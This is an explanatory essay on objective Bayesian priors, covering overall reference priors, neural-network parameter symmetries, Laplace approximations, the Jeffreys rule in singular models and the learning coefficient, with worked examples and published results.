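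Adding 1/m works well when a few types dominate, but it gives poor coverage when failures are spread evenly among the types. Every type then has a true probability of 0.001, yet the 95% upper limit for a type that has not occurred is about 10⁻²³. The limit for any particular type is therefore above 0.001 only if that type appears among the three failures, which happens in 0.3% of datasets. With the Jeffreys prior, the limit for a type that has not occurred is about 0.004, which is above the true probability.

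Reference priors for the individual types cannot be combined into one prior either. If the quantity of interest is one type's probability, and x of the three failures were of that type, the reference posterior is Beta(x + 1/2, 3 − x + 1/2), with mean (x + 1/2)/4. The means are 0.625 for type 240, 0.375 for type 876, and 0.125 for each of the other 998, for a total of 125.75. The probabilities of all the types must add up to 1, so no joint distribution could have these means.

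### Three proposals for an overall prior

No prior can match every reference posterior, so Berger and colleagues looked for one that comes acceptably close for every quantity of interest. They proposed three ways to find it, and other statisticians published criticisms alongside the paper.

Berger and colleagues use a single reference prior when every parameter in the model has the same one, however we rank the parameters. For the normal model, that prior is 1/σ. The parameters share a reference prior whenever the Fisher information matrix is diagonal and each entry is a function of its own parameter multiplied by a function of the others. But the shared prior may not suit quantities calculated from the parameters. In the normal model, the ratio μ/σ has a different reference prior.

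The common prior can also depend on how we write the model. In the bivariate normal model, we can keep the two means and replace σ₁, σ₂ and ρ with three less familiar parameters. All five parameters then share a reference prior, the first right Haar prior, which Berger and colleagues call problematic for μ₂. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, find this disquieting because μ₂ is one of the five. A reference prior can therefore be inadequate for its own quantity of interest, depending on which other parameters we use to write the model.

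The second proposal, the reference distance method, starts from a family of candidate priors. For each quantity of interest, we measure how far a candidate's posterior is from the reference posterior, using the logarithmic divergence from the definition of reference priors. We average this distance over possible datasets and over the quantities, and choose the candidate with the smallest average. For the failure types, the candidates add a constant a to every count. The best value of a is about 0.8/m, which Berger and colleagues round to 1/m.

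The result depends on which family of candidate priors is considered and on the weight given to each quantity. For a normal model in which μ, σ and μ/σ are all of interest, Berger and colleagues considered priors of the form 1/σᵃ and again arrived at 1/σ. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña call this disappointing but unsurprising, since that family contains the reference prior for μ and σ but not the one for μ/σ. Rousseau (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, objects that the result also depends on the sample size. This seems a minor problem in practice, because the best constant barely changed with sample size in Berger and colleagues' calculations.

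The third proposal is a hierarchical model, like the one for the 10,000 means. We choose a family of proper priors with one unknown setting and give that setting its own reference prior. For the failure types, the setting is the constant a. The observed failures, two of one type and one of another, are most probable when a is about 1.4/m. If all three failures had been of different types, the likelihood would have kept rising as a increased, which favors an even spread across types. The data can therefore raise or lower a, whereas the second proposal fixes it in advance.

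This flexibility makes the hierarchical model the most promising of the three for large problems, but someone still has to choose the family of priors. Sivaganesan (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, asks why the normal means should shrink towards zero rather than another value, and notes that the second and third proposals give different priors for the categories. The method can also fail if the family contains improper priors. Berger and colleagues tried it on the infinitely many right Haar priors for the bivariate normal, with equal weight on every direction, and got the same poor prior as from the ordinary average of two. Using the data to select the direction was even worse.

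### The search for a general solution

Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña called the paper "more of a brainstorming than a systematic treatment". Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) agreed in *Rejoinder*, writing that after years of work they had accepted that they would not find a general solution. They think no objective prior is likely to be optimal for everything, and the best we can hope for may be one that is reasonable for everything of interest. They would use a common reference prior where one exists, then a natural hierarchical model if there is one. Failing both, they would try the reference distance method or a geometric mean of the separate reference priors.

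Their later work refines this advice but does not replace it. In a handbook chapter, Berger and colleagues develop the common-prior and hierarchical approaches, and say they know of no model with several parameters in which anyone has verified that the Jeffreys prior is satisfactory. Agenda Bookshop's page for their 2024 book, *Objective Bayesian Inference*, lists overall objective priors among the book's subjects, and Blackwell's description says they recommend the reference prior approach. In his 2025 talk, Berger still held that objective priors should depend on the parameter of interest.

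Larger models make the difficulty worse. Rousseau suspects that the search for an ultimate reference prior "may be a doomed attempt", and complains that the 2015 paper never defines a well-behaved prior. In a regular model with a fixed number of parameters, the effect of the prior fades quickly as data accumulate. If the unknown is a curve, such as a regression function, part of the effect can remain however much data we collect. A prior may estimate the curve well overall but still do badly for a single number calculated from it. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) gives examples in which priors that estimate the whole unknown at the best possible rate fail in this way. It also includes priors that work well for the single number, but these are hard to construct and usually don't achieve the best rate for the whole unknown.

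In their reply to Rousseau, Berger and colleagues accept that a satisfactory overall prior may be impossible in such models. For complex models, they use priors known to work for the components, without any assurance that these will work in combination. This approach can fail in the many-means model. The standard prior for the variance of directly observed normal data is 1/σ², so an engineer might use 1/τ² for the variance of the unknown means. But measurement error alone could have produced the data, so the likelihood does not fall to zero as τ² approaches zero. The prior has infinite mass near zero, and so does the posterior. A slightly modified proper version hides the problem by giving a valid posterior, but that posterior still puts nearly all its probability near zero and almost ignores the data.

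## Do the symmetries of a neural network determine a prior?

Neural networks have far more unknowns than the models discussed so far, but they also have many symmetries. In the normal model, symmetry led to a prior with exact coverage, so we might hope that a network's symmetries would do the same.

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to data. A very small network with one input x and two hidden units computes

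f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x).

Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight w, applies a fixed curve σ, and multiplies the result by another weight a. Two common choices for σ are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a ReLU network with two hidden units predicts how a processor's temperature responds to its load. If w₁ = 2, a₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and a₂ = −4, the network predicts a rise of 6 degrees when the load is one unit above normal and a fall of 4 degrees when it is one unit below.

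### Different weights, same function

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a transformation of a network's weights that leaves its output unchanged for every input and every initial setting of the weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The table shows three of them applied to the engineer's weights.

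| Change | Activation | New w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂ | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | any | −1, −4, 2, 3 | The order of terms in a sum doesn't matter |
| Flip both signs in one unit | tanh | −2, −3, −1, −4 | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| Rescale one unit | ReLU | 20, 0.3, −1, −4 | ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z) |

In a larger network with 100 tanh units in one layer, reorderings and sign flips alone give 100! × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁸, settings that compute the same function. Language models also have continuous symmetries. Their attention heads, which combine information from different words, multiply two weight matrices together, so we can multiply one by any invertible matrix and undo the change by multiplying the other by the inverse.

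### No symmetry connects different functions

Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit connected parameter values that described different distributions, so it could help determine their relative prior weights. A network's parameter symmetries leave the data unchanged and connect only settings that compute the same function. Since invariance fixes the prior only within each orbit, it cannot determine how much prior weight one function should get relative to another. The theorem on exact coverage doesn't apply either, because there is more than one orbit.

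It is easy to make a prior invariant to reorderings and sign flips. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) argues that weights computing the same function should have the same prior probability, and points out that the usual prior, an independent normal distribution for each weight, already satisfies this for reorderings. This holds for any standard deviation, but the choice of standard deviation greatly affects which functions are plausible. For example, a single ReLU unit contributes a slope of a × w. The probability that this slope exceeds 10 in size is about 1 in 90,000 if both weights have a standard deviation of 1, and 78% if both have a standard deviation of 10.

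Functions can also differ in ways that the data do not reveal. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on the exclusive-or task, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Training from random starting weights produced six distinct networks in two families, which solved the task with different functions. We can write down two functions that both fit the four cases exactly:

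- a valley, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is zero wherever the inputs are equal
- a ridge, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is highest where the inputs add up to 1.

When both inputs are 0.5, the valley gives 0 and the ridge gives 1. Both fit the data equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the prior. If these are the only candidates, an engineer who gives them equal prior weight gets an average prediction of 0.5, and one who favors the valley nine to one gets 0.1. No parameter symmetry turns the valley into the ridge, so both engineers can have priors that are invariant under all the parameter symmetries.

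Finding more symmetries would not help determine a prior, because any symmetry of this kind, by definition, connects only weights that compute the same function. Zhao and colleagues report that reorderings and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks under certain conditions, but that ReLU networks can have hidden ones. For instance, a unit that computes ReLU(0 × x + b) outputs zero for every b that is zero or negative, but rescaling cannot turn b = 0 into b = −1. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, outside degenerate cases, once we remove the symmetries of a shallow network, every remaining small change to the weights changes the function.

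In large models, most directions are of this kind. For example, an attention head with inputs of 512 numbers and internal vectors of 64 numbers has 131,072 weights. Its continuous symmetries account for 8,192 dimensions, or about 6%, and invariance does not constrain the prior along the other 94%.

Developers rarely fill this gap with an objective prior, for reasons Fortuin (2021) gives in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*. Such priors tend to require computing the Fisher information matrix, evaluating a long series of integrals, or dividing the weights into quantities of interest and nuisance parameters, all of which are often impractical for networks. Developers commonly use a standard normal prior instead.

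### Scale invariance for single weights

The normal prior is not invariant to rescaling a ReLU unit. With a standard deviation of 1, its density is about 10⁸⁴ times as high at w = 2, a = 3 as at w = 20, a = 0.3, although both settings compute the same function. This does no harm if we can calculate the posterior exactly, because predictions depend only on the total probability of all the settings that compute each function.

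Requiring exact invariance under rescaling, on the other hand, is fatal. Take one ReLU unit with w positive:

1. Rescaling turns (w, a) into (cw, a/c). It stretches a small rectangle by c in one direction and shrinks it by c in the other, so the area stays the same. An invariant prior must therefore have the same density at both points, which means it is a function g(s) of the slope s = aw.
2. If we describe the unit by s and w instead of a and w, the density becomes g(s)/w.
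3. The likelihood depends only on s. The posterior mass is therefore an integral over s multiplied by the integral of 1/w from zero to infinity, which is infinite.

More data cannot fix this, because the likelihood is constant along an orbit. The engineer can avoid the problem by keeping one parameter setting for each function, such as the one with w = |a|, but she must then choose g without help from the symmetry.

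We could determine g with a stronger requirement, that the prior stay the same when we rescale each weight separately. The prior would then have to be proportional to 1/|w| for every weight, by the argument Jaynes used for scales. This prior is called log-uniform because it is flat in log |w|. But rescaling one weight alone is not a symmetry of the network, because multiplying w by ten with a unchanged makes the predicted slope ten times as steep.

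Kingma, Salimans and Welling used the log-uniform prior in their 2015 method, variational dropout. Dropout adds random noise to a network during training to stop it from fitting the training data too closely. In the version they studied, the noise multiplies each weight, so larger weights get proportionally larger noise. They interpreted the noisy weights as an approximate posterior and chose a prior for which the penalty on the posterior for departing from the prior does not depend on a weight's average size. The log-uniform prior has this property because it treats all scales alike.

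Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, proved that the resulting posterior generally has infinite mass. Their simplest example is a logistic regression with one weight, in which the probability that y = 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Suppose we have one observation, with x = 1 and y = 1. The likelihood is then 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and the posterior has infinite mass in two places:

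- **Large positive w.** For w above 1, the likelihood is at least 0.73. The posterior mass there is at least 0.73 times the integral of 1/w from 1 to infinity, which is infinite.
- **w near zero.** The likelihood is close to 1/2, and the integral of 1/|w| over any interval around zero is infinite.

If we cut the prior off at very small and very large weights, the posterior is proper but depends on the cut-offs. The likelihoods of w and −w add up to 1, so we learn nothing about the size of the weight from the observation. If we keep only sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶, the posterior probability that the size is below 0.001 is 1/4. If we reduce the lower limit to 10⁻¹², it is 1/2.

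One more observation, with x = 1 and y = 0, would make the mass at large weights finite, because very large weights of either sign would then fit badly. The mass near zero would still be infinite, because the likelihood at w = 0 after n observations is 1/2ⁿ, which is never zero. The prior 1/σ doesn't have this problem for the processor's temperature, because differing readings are impossible if σ is zero. But a network can usually still produce its data with one weight set to zero, since that removes only one connection. Hron and colleagues' proof requires only that the likelihood be continuous and above zero at w = 0 for some weight, and standard networks meet this condition.

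Variational dropout still runs, because its training objective is finite apart from a constant. Later researchers found that it could set many weights close to zero and explained this with Bayesian arguments. Hron and colleagues accept that the method may be useful but reject this explanation, and they conclude that the method's uncertainty estimates do not have their usual meaning.

### Symmetries of the task

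A task can have symmetries of its own. Rotating an image of a galaxy doesn't change the galaxy's type, and the energy of a molecule doesn't depend on the order in which we list its atoms. A function is invariant if transforming its input in such a way leaves its output unchanged. It is equivariant if the output transforms along with the input, as when rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces on its atoms.

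Developers can build these properties into a network by making some of its weights equal. For example, the two-unit network

a σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + a σ(w₂x₁ + w₁x₂)

gives the same output when we swap its inputs, because the swap only exchanges the two terms. It has three free weights instead of six. For a molecule, a network can apply the same calculation to every atom and add up the results.

Building in a correct symmetry removes functions that we know are wrong, but we still need a prior over the ones that remain. The exclusive-or task is unchanged when we swap the inputs, and so are both the valley and the ridge. Fortuin describes a common view that normal priors on the weights are good enough and that developers should express their assumptions through the architecture instead. But building this symmetry into the architecture does not help us choose between the valley and the ridge.

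A task symmetry can do more if we require the prior as a whole to respect it, instead of each function. If we exchange 0 and 1 in both the first input and the output, the four cases of exclusive-or stay the same, but for inputs between 0 and 1 the function with the valley becomes the one with the ridge. A prior that respects this exchange must give the two functions equal weight. Unlike reordering hidden units, the exchange turns one function into a different one.

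Even so, the symmetry does not determine the uncertainty. A four-unit network can also compute the average of the valley and the ridge. The exchange leaves this function unchanged, so the symmetry allows any prior weight on it. When both inputs are 0.5, every prior that respects the exchange predicts 0.5 on average. But an engineer who puts all her weight on the average function is certain of 0.5, while one who splits hers equally between the valley and the ridge expects either 0 or 1.

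Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, studied how built-in symmetries affect calibration. A wrong symmetry limits accuracy. In one of their examples, 20 points lie on a circle and six have a different label from the rest. A classifier that ignores rotation must give all 20 the same label, so it gets at least 30% wrong. But it can still be perfectly calibrated if it is right on 70% of the points and always reports 70% confidence. Their claim that calibration is provably worse when the symmetry is wrong is therefore too strong, since their theorems only put limits on the calibration error.

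Their experiments show that wrong symmetries can do harm. They built an artificial dataset of spirals at different heights and trained a network that could not use height. When height mattered for most points, the network's accuracy was below about 70%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy reached 25 percentage points.

Correct symmetries did not reliably improve calibration. In Berman and colleagues' tests on galaxy images, networks that respected more rotations were more accurate, but their calibration error did not fall steadily. The team also predicted chemical properties that have no random component, so an ideal model would attribute none of its uncertainty to noise. They compared a network that respected rotations, reflections and shifts with one that did not, on ten properties where the two were similarly accurate. The symmetric network attributed less uncertainty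 to noise for four properties and more for six.

### Making approximations independent of the weights

Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for large networks, so developers use approximations, which can give different results for different weights that compute the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that this is a fault because a quantity that changes while the function stays the same reflects the particular weights, not what the network has learned.

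Reorderings cause problems for approximations that blend equivalent settings. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) proves that if reordering the units leaves the prior unchanged, it also leaves the posterior unchanged. Every peak of the posterior therefore has a copy for each reordering. Averaging the engineer's weights with their reordered copy gives both units w = 0.5 and a = −0.5. When the load is one unit above normal, the averaged network predicts that the temperature falls by half a degree, whereas both original settings predict a rise of 6 degrees.

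Rescaling affects the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. The spread of that distribution depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. Suppose a one-unit ReLU network predicts 6 at x = 1, with one observation there, a noise standard deviation of 1 and a standard normal prior. Networks drawn from the approximation predict 5.57 on average if training ended at w = 2 and a = 3, and 5.99 if it ended at w = 20 and a = 0.3. The average is below 6 because the draws are spread around a straight line, while the weights that give the same function lie on a curve.

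This effect can ruin predictions in larger networks. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of using the Laplace approximation. Sampled Laplace draws weights from the normal distribution and runs the network with them. Linearized Laplace draws the same weights but replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights. The paper's own method, Laplace diffusion, takes many small random steps from the trained weights, recalculating at each step which directions change the predictions on the training data and moving only in those. The table shows the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10).

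| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST calibration error | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Laplace | 14.6% | 0.443 | 71.7% | 0.221 |
| Linearized Laplace | 92.6% | 0.251 | 86.3% | 0.337 |
| Laplace diffusion | 98.7% | 0.137 | 90.5% | 0.259 |

The diffusion was the most accurate on both datasets, though sampled Laplace had a lower calibration error on the photographs. The networks were small, with 44,000 and 270,000 weights. The results are good evidence that ignoring equivalent weights caused much of the trouble with sampled Laplace.

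However, Roy and colleagues define equivalence broadly. They treat two settings as equivalent if a continuous path connects them along which the predictions on the training inputs stay the same, even if predictions on new inputs change. In a four-unit network trained on exclusive-or, we can gradually turn down the two units that form the valley while turning up the two that form the ridge. The four training predictions never change, but the prediction at the midpoint goes from 0 to 1. Laplace diffusion does not follow this path, so it leaves out a real source of uncertainty.

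Roy and colleagues also describe a diffusion that follows only such paths, and its predictions can vary on new inputs. But the training data do not limit how far it should go. They note that in the Laplace approximation, all the spread in these directions comes from the prior. In their experiments, this was a normal prior on the weights, and they had to choose its width. For the photographs, they made it narrow because sampled Laplace did not otherwise give meaningful results.

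## What happens when the Jeffreys rule is applied to a neural network?

The Jeffreys rule needs only the Fisher information, so it might supply the prior over functions that a network's symmetries do not determine. But the rule uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which in a neural network is zero at some settings of the weights and sometimes at all of them. Statisticians call a model singular if its Fisher information matrix cannot be inverted at some parameter values. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) describes almost all models that extract hidden structure as singular, including neural networks and mixtures of normal distributions.

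### Weights that the data cannot separate

Suppose one ReLU unit predicts how far a processor's temperature rises at a positive load x, and the readings have normal noise with standard deviation 1. With w positive, the prediction is f(x) = awx. For noise of this kind, each entry of the Fisher information matrix is the average product of two derivatives of f. The derivative is wx with respect to a, and ax with respect to w, so the matrix is the average of x² multiplied by

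| | a | w |
|---|---|---|
| a | w² | aw |
| w | aw | a² |

The determinant of the Fisher information matrix is w²a² − (aw)² = 0 for every a and w. Multiplying w by ten and dividing a by ten leaves the function unchanged, so the data provide no information in that direction. The Jeffreys density is therefore zero everywhere, and we cannot rescale it into a prior.

We can remove the redundancy by describing the unit with its slope s = aw. The Fisher information for s is constant, so the Jeffreys prior for the slope is flat. The Jeffreys rule therefore determines how to weight different slopes, which invariance under rescaling did not do in the previous section. If we remove the redundancy by keeping only the settings with w = |a| instead, we get the same prior on slopes, because the Jeffreys rule gives equivalent priors under any smooth one-to-one change of parameters.

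The determinant can still be zero after we remove the rescaling. The Fisher information is an average over inputs, so the engineer must say which inputs she expects. If she uses only the inputs in her dataset, the rank of the matrix for a network with one output cannot exceed the number of distinct inputs. A two-unit ReLU network for the exclusive-or task has nine weights and biases. Seven parameters remain after we remove the rescaling of each unit, but there are only four distinct inputs, so the determinant is zero everywhere. She could treat all networks that agree on those four inputs as one, but that would ignore the difference between the valley and the ridge, which matters for new inputs. Or she could assume a continuous distribution of inputs, but the prior would then depend on that choice.

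### A smooth network with two weights

A tanh unit has no rescaling symmetry, so the Jeffreys rule gives a usable density. Let f(x) = a tanh(bx), again with noise of standard deviation 1, and suppose the engineer takes half her readings at a load of 1 and half at a load of 2. Writing t₁ for tanh(b) and t₂ for tanh(2b), the square root of the determinant is |a| × h(b), where

h(b) = ½ |2t₁(1 − t₂²) − t₂(1 − t₁²)|.

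When b is small, h(b) is approximately 2|b|³, so halving b reduces the density to about an eighth. One factor of b appears because changing a has little effect on the output when b is small. The other two appear because the network is then almost a straight line with slope ab, so changing either a or b mainly changes the slope. Only the slight bend in the line distinguishes the two changes. Other input distributions also give |b|³, with a different constant, as long as the inputs are not all the same distance from zero.

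The density is therefore zero if a = 0 or b = 0. In both cases the network computes its simplest function, which is zero at every load. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, analyze a similar unit with several inputs. They point out that all the weight settings on these two lines give the same function, so the lines are a single point in the space of functions.

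We can see the effect by plotting the two predictions, m₁ = f(1) and m₂ = f(2), against each other. The ratio m₂/m₁ equals 2/(1 + t₁²), which lies between 1 and 2, so the possible predictions fill two narrow wedges, one positive and one negative, that meet at (0, 0). The Jeffreys prior is flat over the area of these wedges. Each wedge has very little area near its tip, so the prior gives very little weight to functions close to zero.

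Coverage falls as a result. Suppose the load has no effect, so the true function is zero everywhere. The posterior is a normal distribution centered on the two average readings and restricted to the wedges. A 95% credible interval for either prediction misses zero whenever more than 97.5% of the posterior lies in one wedge. Direct calculation shows that the interval contains zero in only about 84% of datasets. More data do not improve coverage, because the wedges have the same shape at every scale. The theorems on matching priors do not apply here, because they assume a regular model, in which the Fisher information matrix can always be inverted.

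### The learning coefficient

Bayesian model comparison uses the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. For a large class of models, minus its logarithm is approximately

(total log loss of the true function) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where λ is called the learning coefficient and m, its multiplicity, is a whole number. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives the familiar penalty of ½ log n per parameter. In a singular model, λ depends on the true function and on the prior.

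*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains λ in terms of the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. A small λ means that many settings are nearly as good as the best one. To include the prior, we measure the prior probability of these settings instead of their volume.

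If the true function is zero, the tanh network's expected excess loss is proportional to a²b² when a and b are near zero. With a and b both restricted to between −1 and 1, a flat prior puts 5.6% of its probability on weights with |ab| below 0.01, and 0.8% on those with |ab| below 0.001. For a prior proportional to |a||b|³, the figures are 0.02% and 0.0002%. Lowering the |ab| threshold tenfold therefore reduces the probability by a factor of only about seven under the flat prior and a hundred under the other, while the loss at the threshold falls by a factor of a hundred.

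Watanabe gives a formula for λ when the loss behaves like a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂), and the prior like |u₁|^(h₁) × |u₂|^(h₂). λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) among the variables, and the multiplicity is the number of variables that share this value. The tanh network already has this form, with k = 1 for both weights.

| Prior | h for a | h for b | (h + 1)/2 for a | (h + 1)/2 for b | λ | m |
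|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Jeffreys | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Most models need a change of variables first. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a suitable one exists, but finding it can be hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers only models with two parameters.

The table agrees with the general theory. Watanabe states that the Jeffreys prior is zero at singularities and that λ is then at least d/2. *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) explains that λ is at most d/2 for a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, but can exceed d/2 if the prior is zero at the singularities. For the Jeffreys prior, it cites Theorem 7.4 of Watanabe's 2009 book. The tanh network has two parameters, so its λ under the Jeffreys prior equals the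 lower bound, d/2 = 1.

Drton and Plummer also tested the theory by simulation, fitting a mixture of two normal distributions, with three unknown parameters, to between 50 and 100 observations. When the data came from two distributions, the marginal likelihood fell at a rate that implied a λ of 1.49, close to the regular value of 1.5. When the data came from a single normal distribution, the implied value was 0.81, much closer to the theoretical 0.75 than to 1.5. The penalty is therefore awkward to use, because it depends on the true distribution, which is what the statistician wants to find out. Drton and Plummer deal with this by averaging over the possible answers.

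### What λ implies for predictions

*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) relates λ to generalization. The expected log loss on a new observation exceeds the lowest possible value by about λ/n. If the true function is zero and n is large, the excess loss is therefore about twice as high under the Jeffreys prior as under the flat prior. If the true function is a tanh curve with a = 1 and b = 1, the model is regular at that point and λ is 1 under both priors.

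To leading order, the Jeffreys prior gives the same excess loss for every true function, while the flat prior gives a lower excess loss when the true function is simple. This fits the earlier result that the Jeffreys prior equalizes excess loss across parameter values in regular models. But in a model with many redundant weights, equalizing the excess loss makes it high.

Amari and colleagues found a much larger gap for a tanh unit with many inputs. They fixed the length of the input weight vector, leaving its direction and the strength of the unit's output unknown. When the true function was zero, a uniform prior on the strength gave an expected excess loss of 1/(2n), regardless of the number of inputs. The Jeffreys prior gave (d + 1)/(2n), where d + 1 is the total number of unknowns, so with 100 unknowns its expected excess loss is 100 times as large.

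This is a strong argument against using the Jeffreys prior to predict with a network that is larger than the task requires, but a weaker argument for any particular alternative. Amari and colleagues warn that a smooth prior on the weights favors singular points by an infinite factor if we compare densities over functions, and they know of no theory for choosing such a prior. An engineer who uses a smooth prior may therefore understate a real but weak effect.

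The flat prior's advantage also depends on the scale on which it is flat. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) explains that λ stays the same when we change coordinates smoothly and convert the prior accordingly. But a prior that is flat on a new scale is a different prior and can have a different λ. If the engineer makes her prior flat in the squares of a and b, keeping their signs, its density on the original weights is proportional to |a||b|. Then λ is 1, the same as for the Jeffreys prior, and the advantage disappears.

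Lau and colleagues estimated a local version of λ in networks with up to 100 million parameters. They started from the trained weights, sampled nearby weights, and measured how much the training loss rose on average. In an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller training batches led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) proposes an alternative that uses the rate at which the Fisher information vanishes near a singularity and needs no sampling.

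Lau and colleagues' method uses a normal prior centered on the trained weights, so the prior density is positive at those weights. A Jeffreys prior would be a poor substitute because it keeps λ at d/2 or above, even when the network has learned something very simple.

### Lee's priors for small networks

The statistician Herbert Lee worked on default priors for feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. In *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks*, Lee proposed a flat prior, partly because it allows a simpler simulation algorithm than the complicated priors then in use. *Priors for Neural Networks* (Lee, 2003) introduced Jeffreys priors for these models. *Default Priors for Neural Network Classification* (Lee, 2005) discussed flat, Jeffreys and reference priors, and argued that prior opinions about network parameters are hard to express because the parameters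 are difficult or impossible to interpret.

The flat prior needs bounds. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, report that an unbounded flat prior can give a posterior of infinite mass, and that Lee avoided this by limiting some of the parameters. The tanh unit shows two ways in which the mass can become infinite:

- **Large b.** As b increases, the curve turns into a step that jumps from −a to a at zero load. Increasing b further hardly changes the predictions, so the likelihood levels off above zero, and its integral over b is infinite.
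- **Large a and small b.** If a increases while the slope s = ab stays fixed, the curve turns into a straight line, and the likelihood again levels off. In terms of a and s, the flat prior has density 1/|a|, whose integral to infinity is infinite.

Bounds make the posterior proper, but the conclusions can depend on them. If the engineer doubles a large upper limit on the size of b, the posterior odds that the response is a step rather than a curve roughly double, whatever the data.

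Lee also required the outputs of the hidden units in each layer to be linearly independent. Otherwise two units could compute almost the same curve and have huge output weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel. Infinitely many such combinations fit the data about equally well. According to Papamarkou and colleagues, Lee proved that the restricted flat prior gives a consistent posterior, which settles on the truth as data accumulate. They add that the choice of bounds depends on the network's symmetries, because the bounds determine which equivalent settings are included.

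For the single tanh unit with two loads, the Jeffreys prior needs no bounds to give a proper posterior, because h(b) falls quickly as b increases. Its weakness there is the lack of weight near the zero function. Few people have pursued either approach in larger networks. Papamarkou and colleagues knew of only two published lines of research on objective priors for neural networks: Lee's 2007 derivation of Jeffreys and reference priors, and Nalisnick's 2018 work, which approximated reference priors by simulation.

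### Jeffreys priors for mixtures

Mixture models are also singular. If a component has zero weight, its mean and standard deviation have no effect on the data, just as b has no effect in the tanh network when a is zero. *Jeffreys priors for mixture estimation* (Grazian and Robert, 2017) studies the Jeffreys prior for these models in detail.

They prove that the posterior has infinite mass when all the parameters of a mixture of location–scale distributions are unknown, and also when only the locations are unknown and there are more than two components. As in the earlier mixture with one unknown mean, this happens because all the observations, however many there are, could have come from the other components.

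Grazian and Robert list two components with unknown locations as an exception, but this appears to be a mistake. If each observation is equally likely to come from either component, the Jeffreys density approaches a positive constant as the locations move apart, so the posterior mass is infinite by the same argument.

The rule does work when only the component weights in a mixture model are unknown. The prior then has finite mass and puts much of it near zero weights, so it favors mixtures with few important components. Grazian and Robert used it for the weights, chose a hierarchical prior for the means and standard deviations, and proved that the resulting posterior is proper. When they fitted a ten-component model to the speeds of 82 galaxies, only five components had weights clearly above zero. This behavior is useful, but it comes from applying the Jeffreys rule only to the weights.

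### A cosmological model with about ten parameters

The Jeffreys prior is easier to use when the data measure every parameter reasonably well. Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026), in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys Prior*, used it to study the expansion of the universe. In the standard model, the density of dark energy is constant, while a rival model lets it change over time and has two extra parameters, w₀ and wₐ. Both models contain nuisance parameters. With flat priors, averaging over a wide range of nuisance values can pull the estimates of w₀ and wₐ away from the best fit, and cosmologists have used the Jeffreys prior to reduce this effect.

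The Jeffreys prior made little difference to the estimates. The posteriors for w₀ and wₐ moved slightly towards the best fit, and were almost the same as with flat priors when the data included supernovae. A typical run took about three hours instead of 30 minutes, because the program had to calculate the Fisher information at every step.

With one set of supernova data, flat priors favored evolving dark energy by about 38 to 1, while the Jeffreys prior favored constant dark energy by about 250 to 1. The Jeffreys prior is largest near w₀ = wₐ = 0, where dark energy would behave like ordinary matter and the expansion of the universe would not accelerate. Most of the evolving model's prior weight therefore falls on universes that the data rule out. The pattern is similar when we compare the tanh network with a model that contains only the zero function. If the zero function is true, the evidence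 for the simpler model grows in proportion to n under the Jeffreys prior but only to √n/log n under the flat prior.

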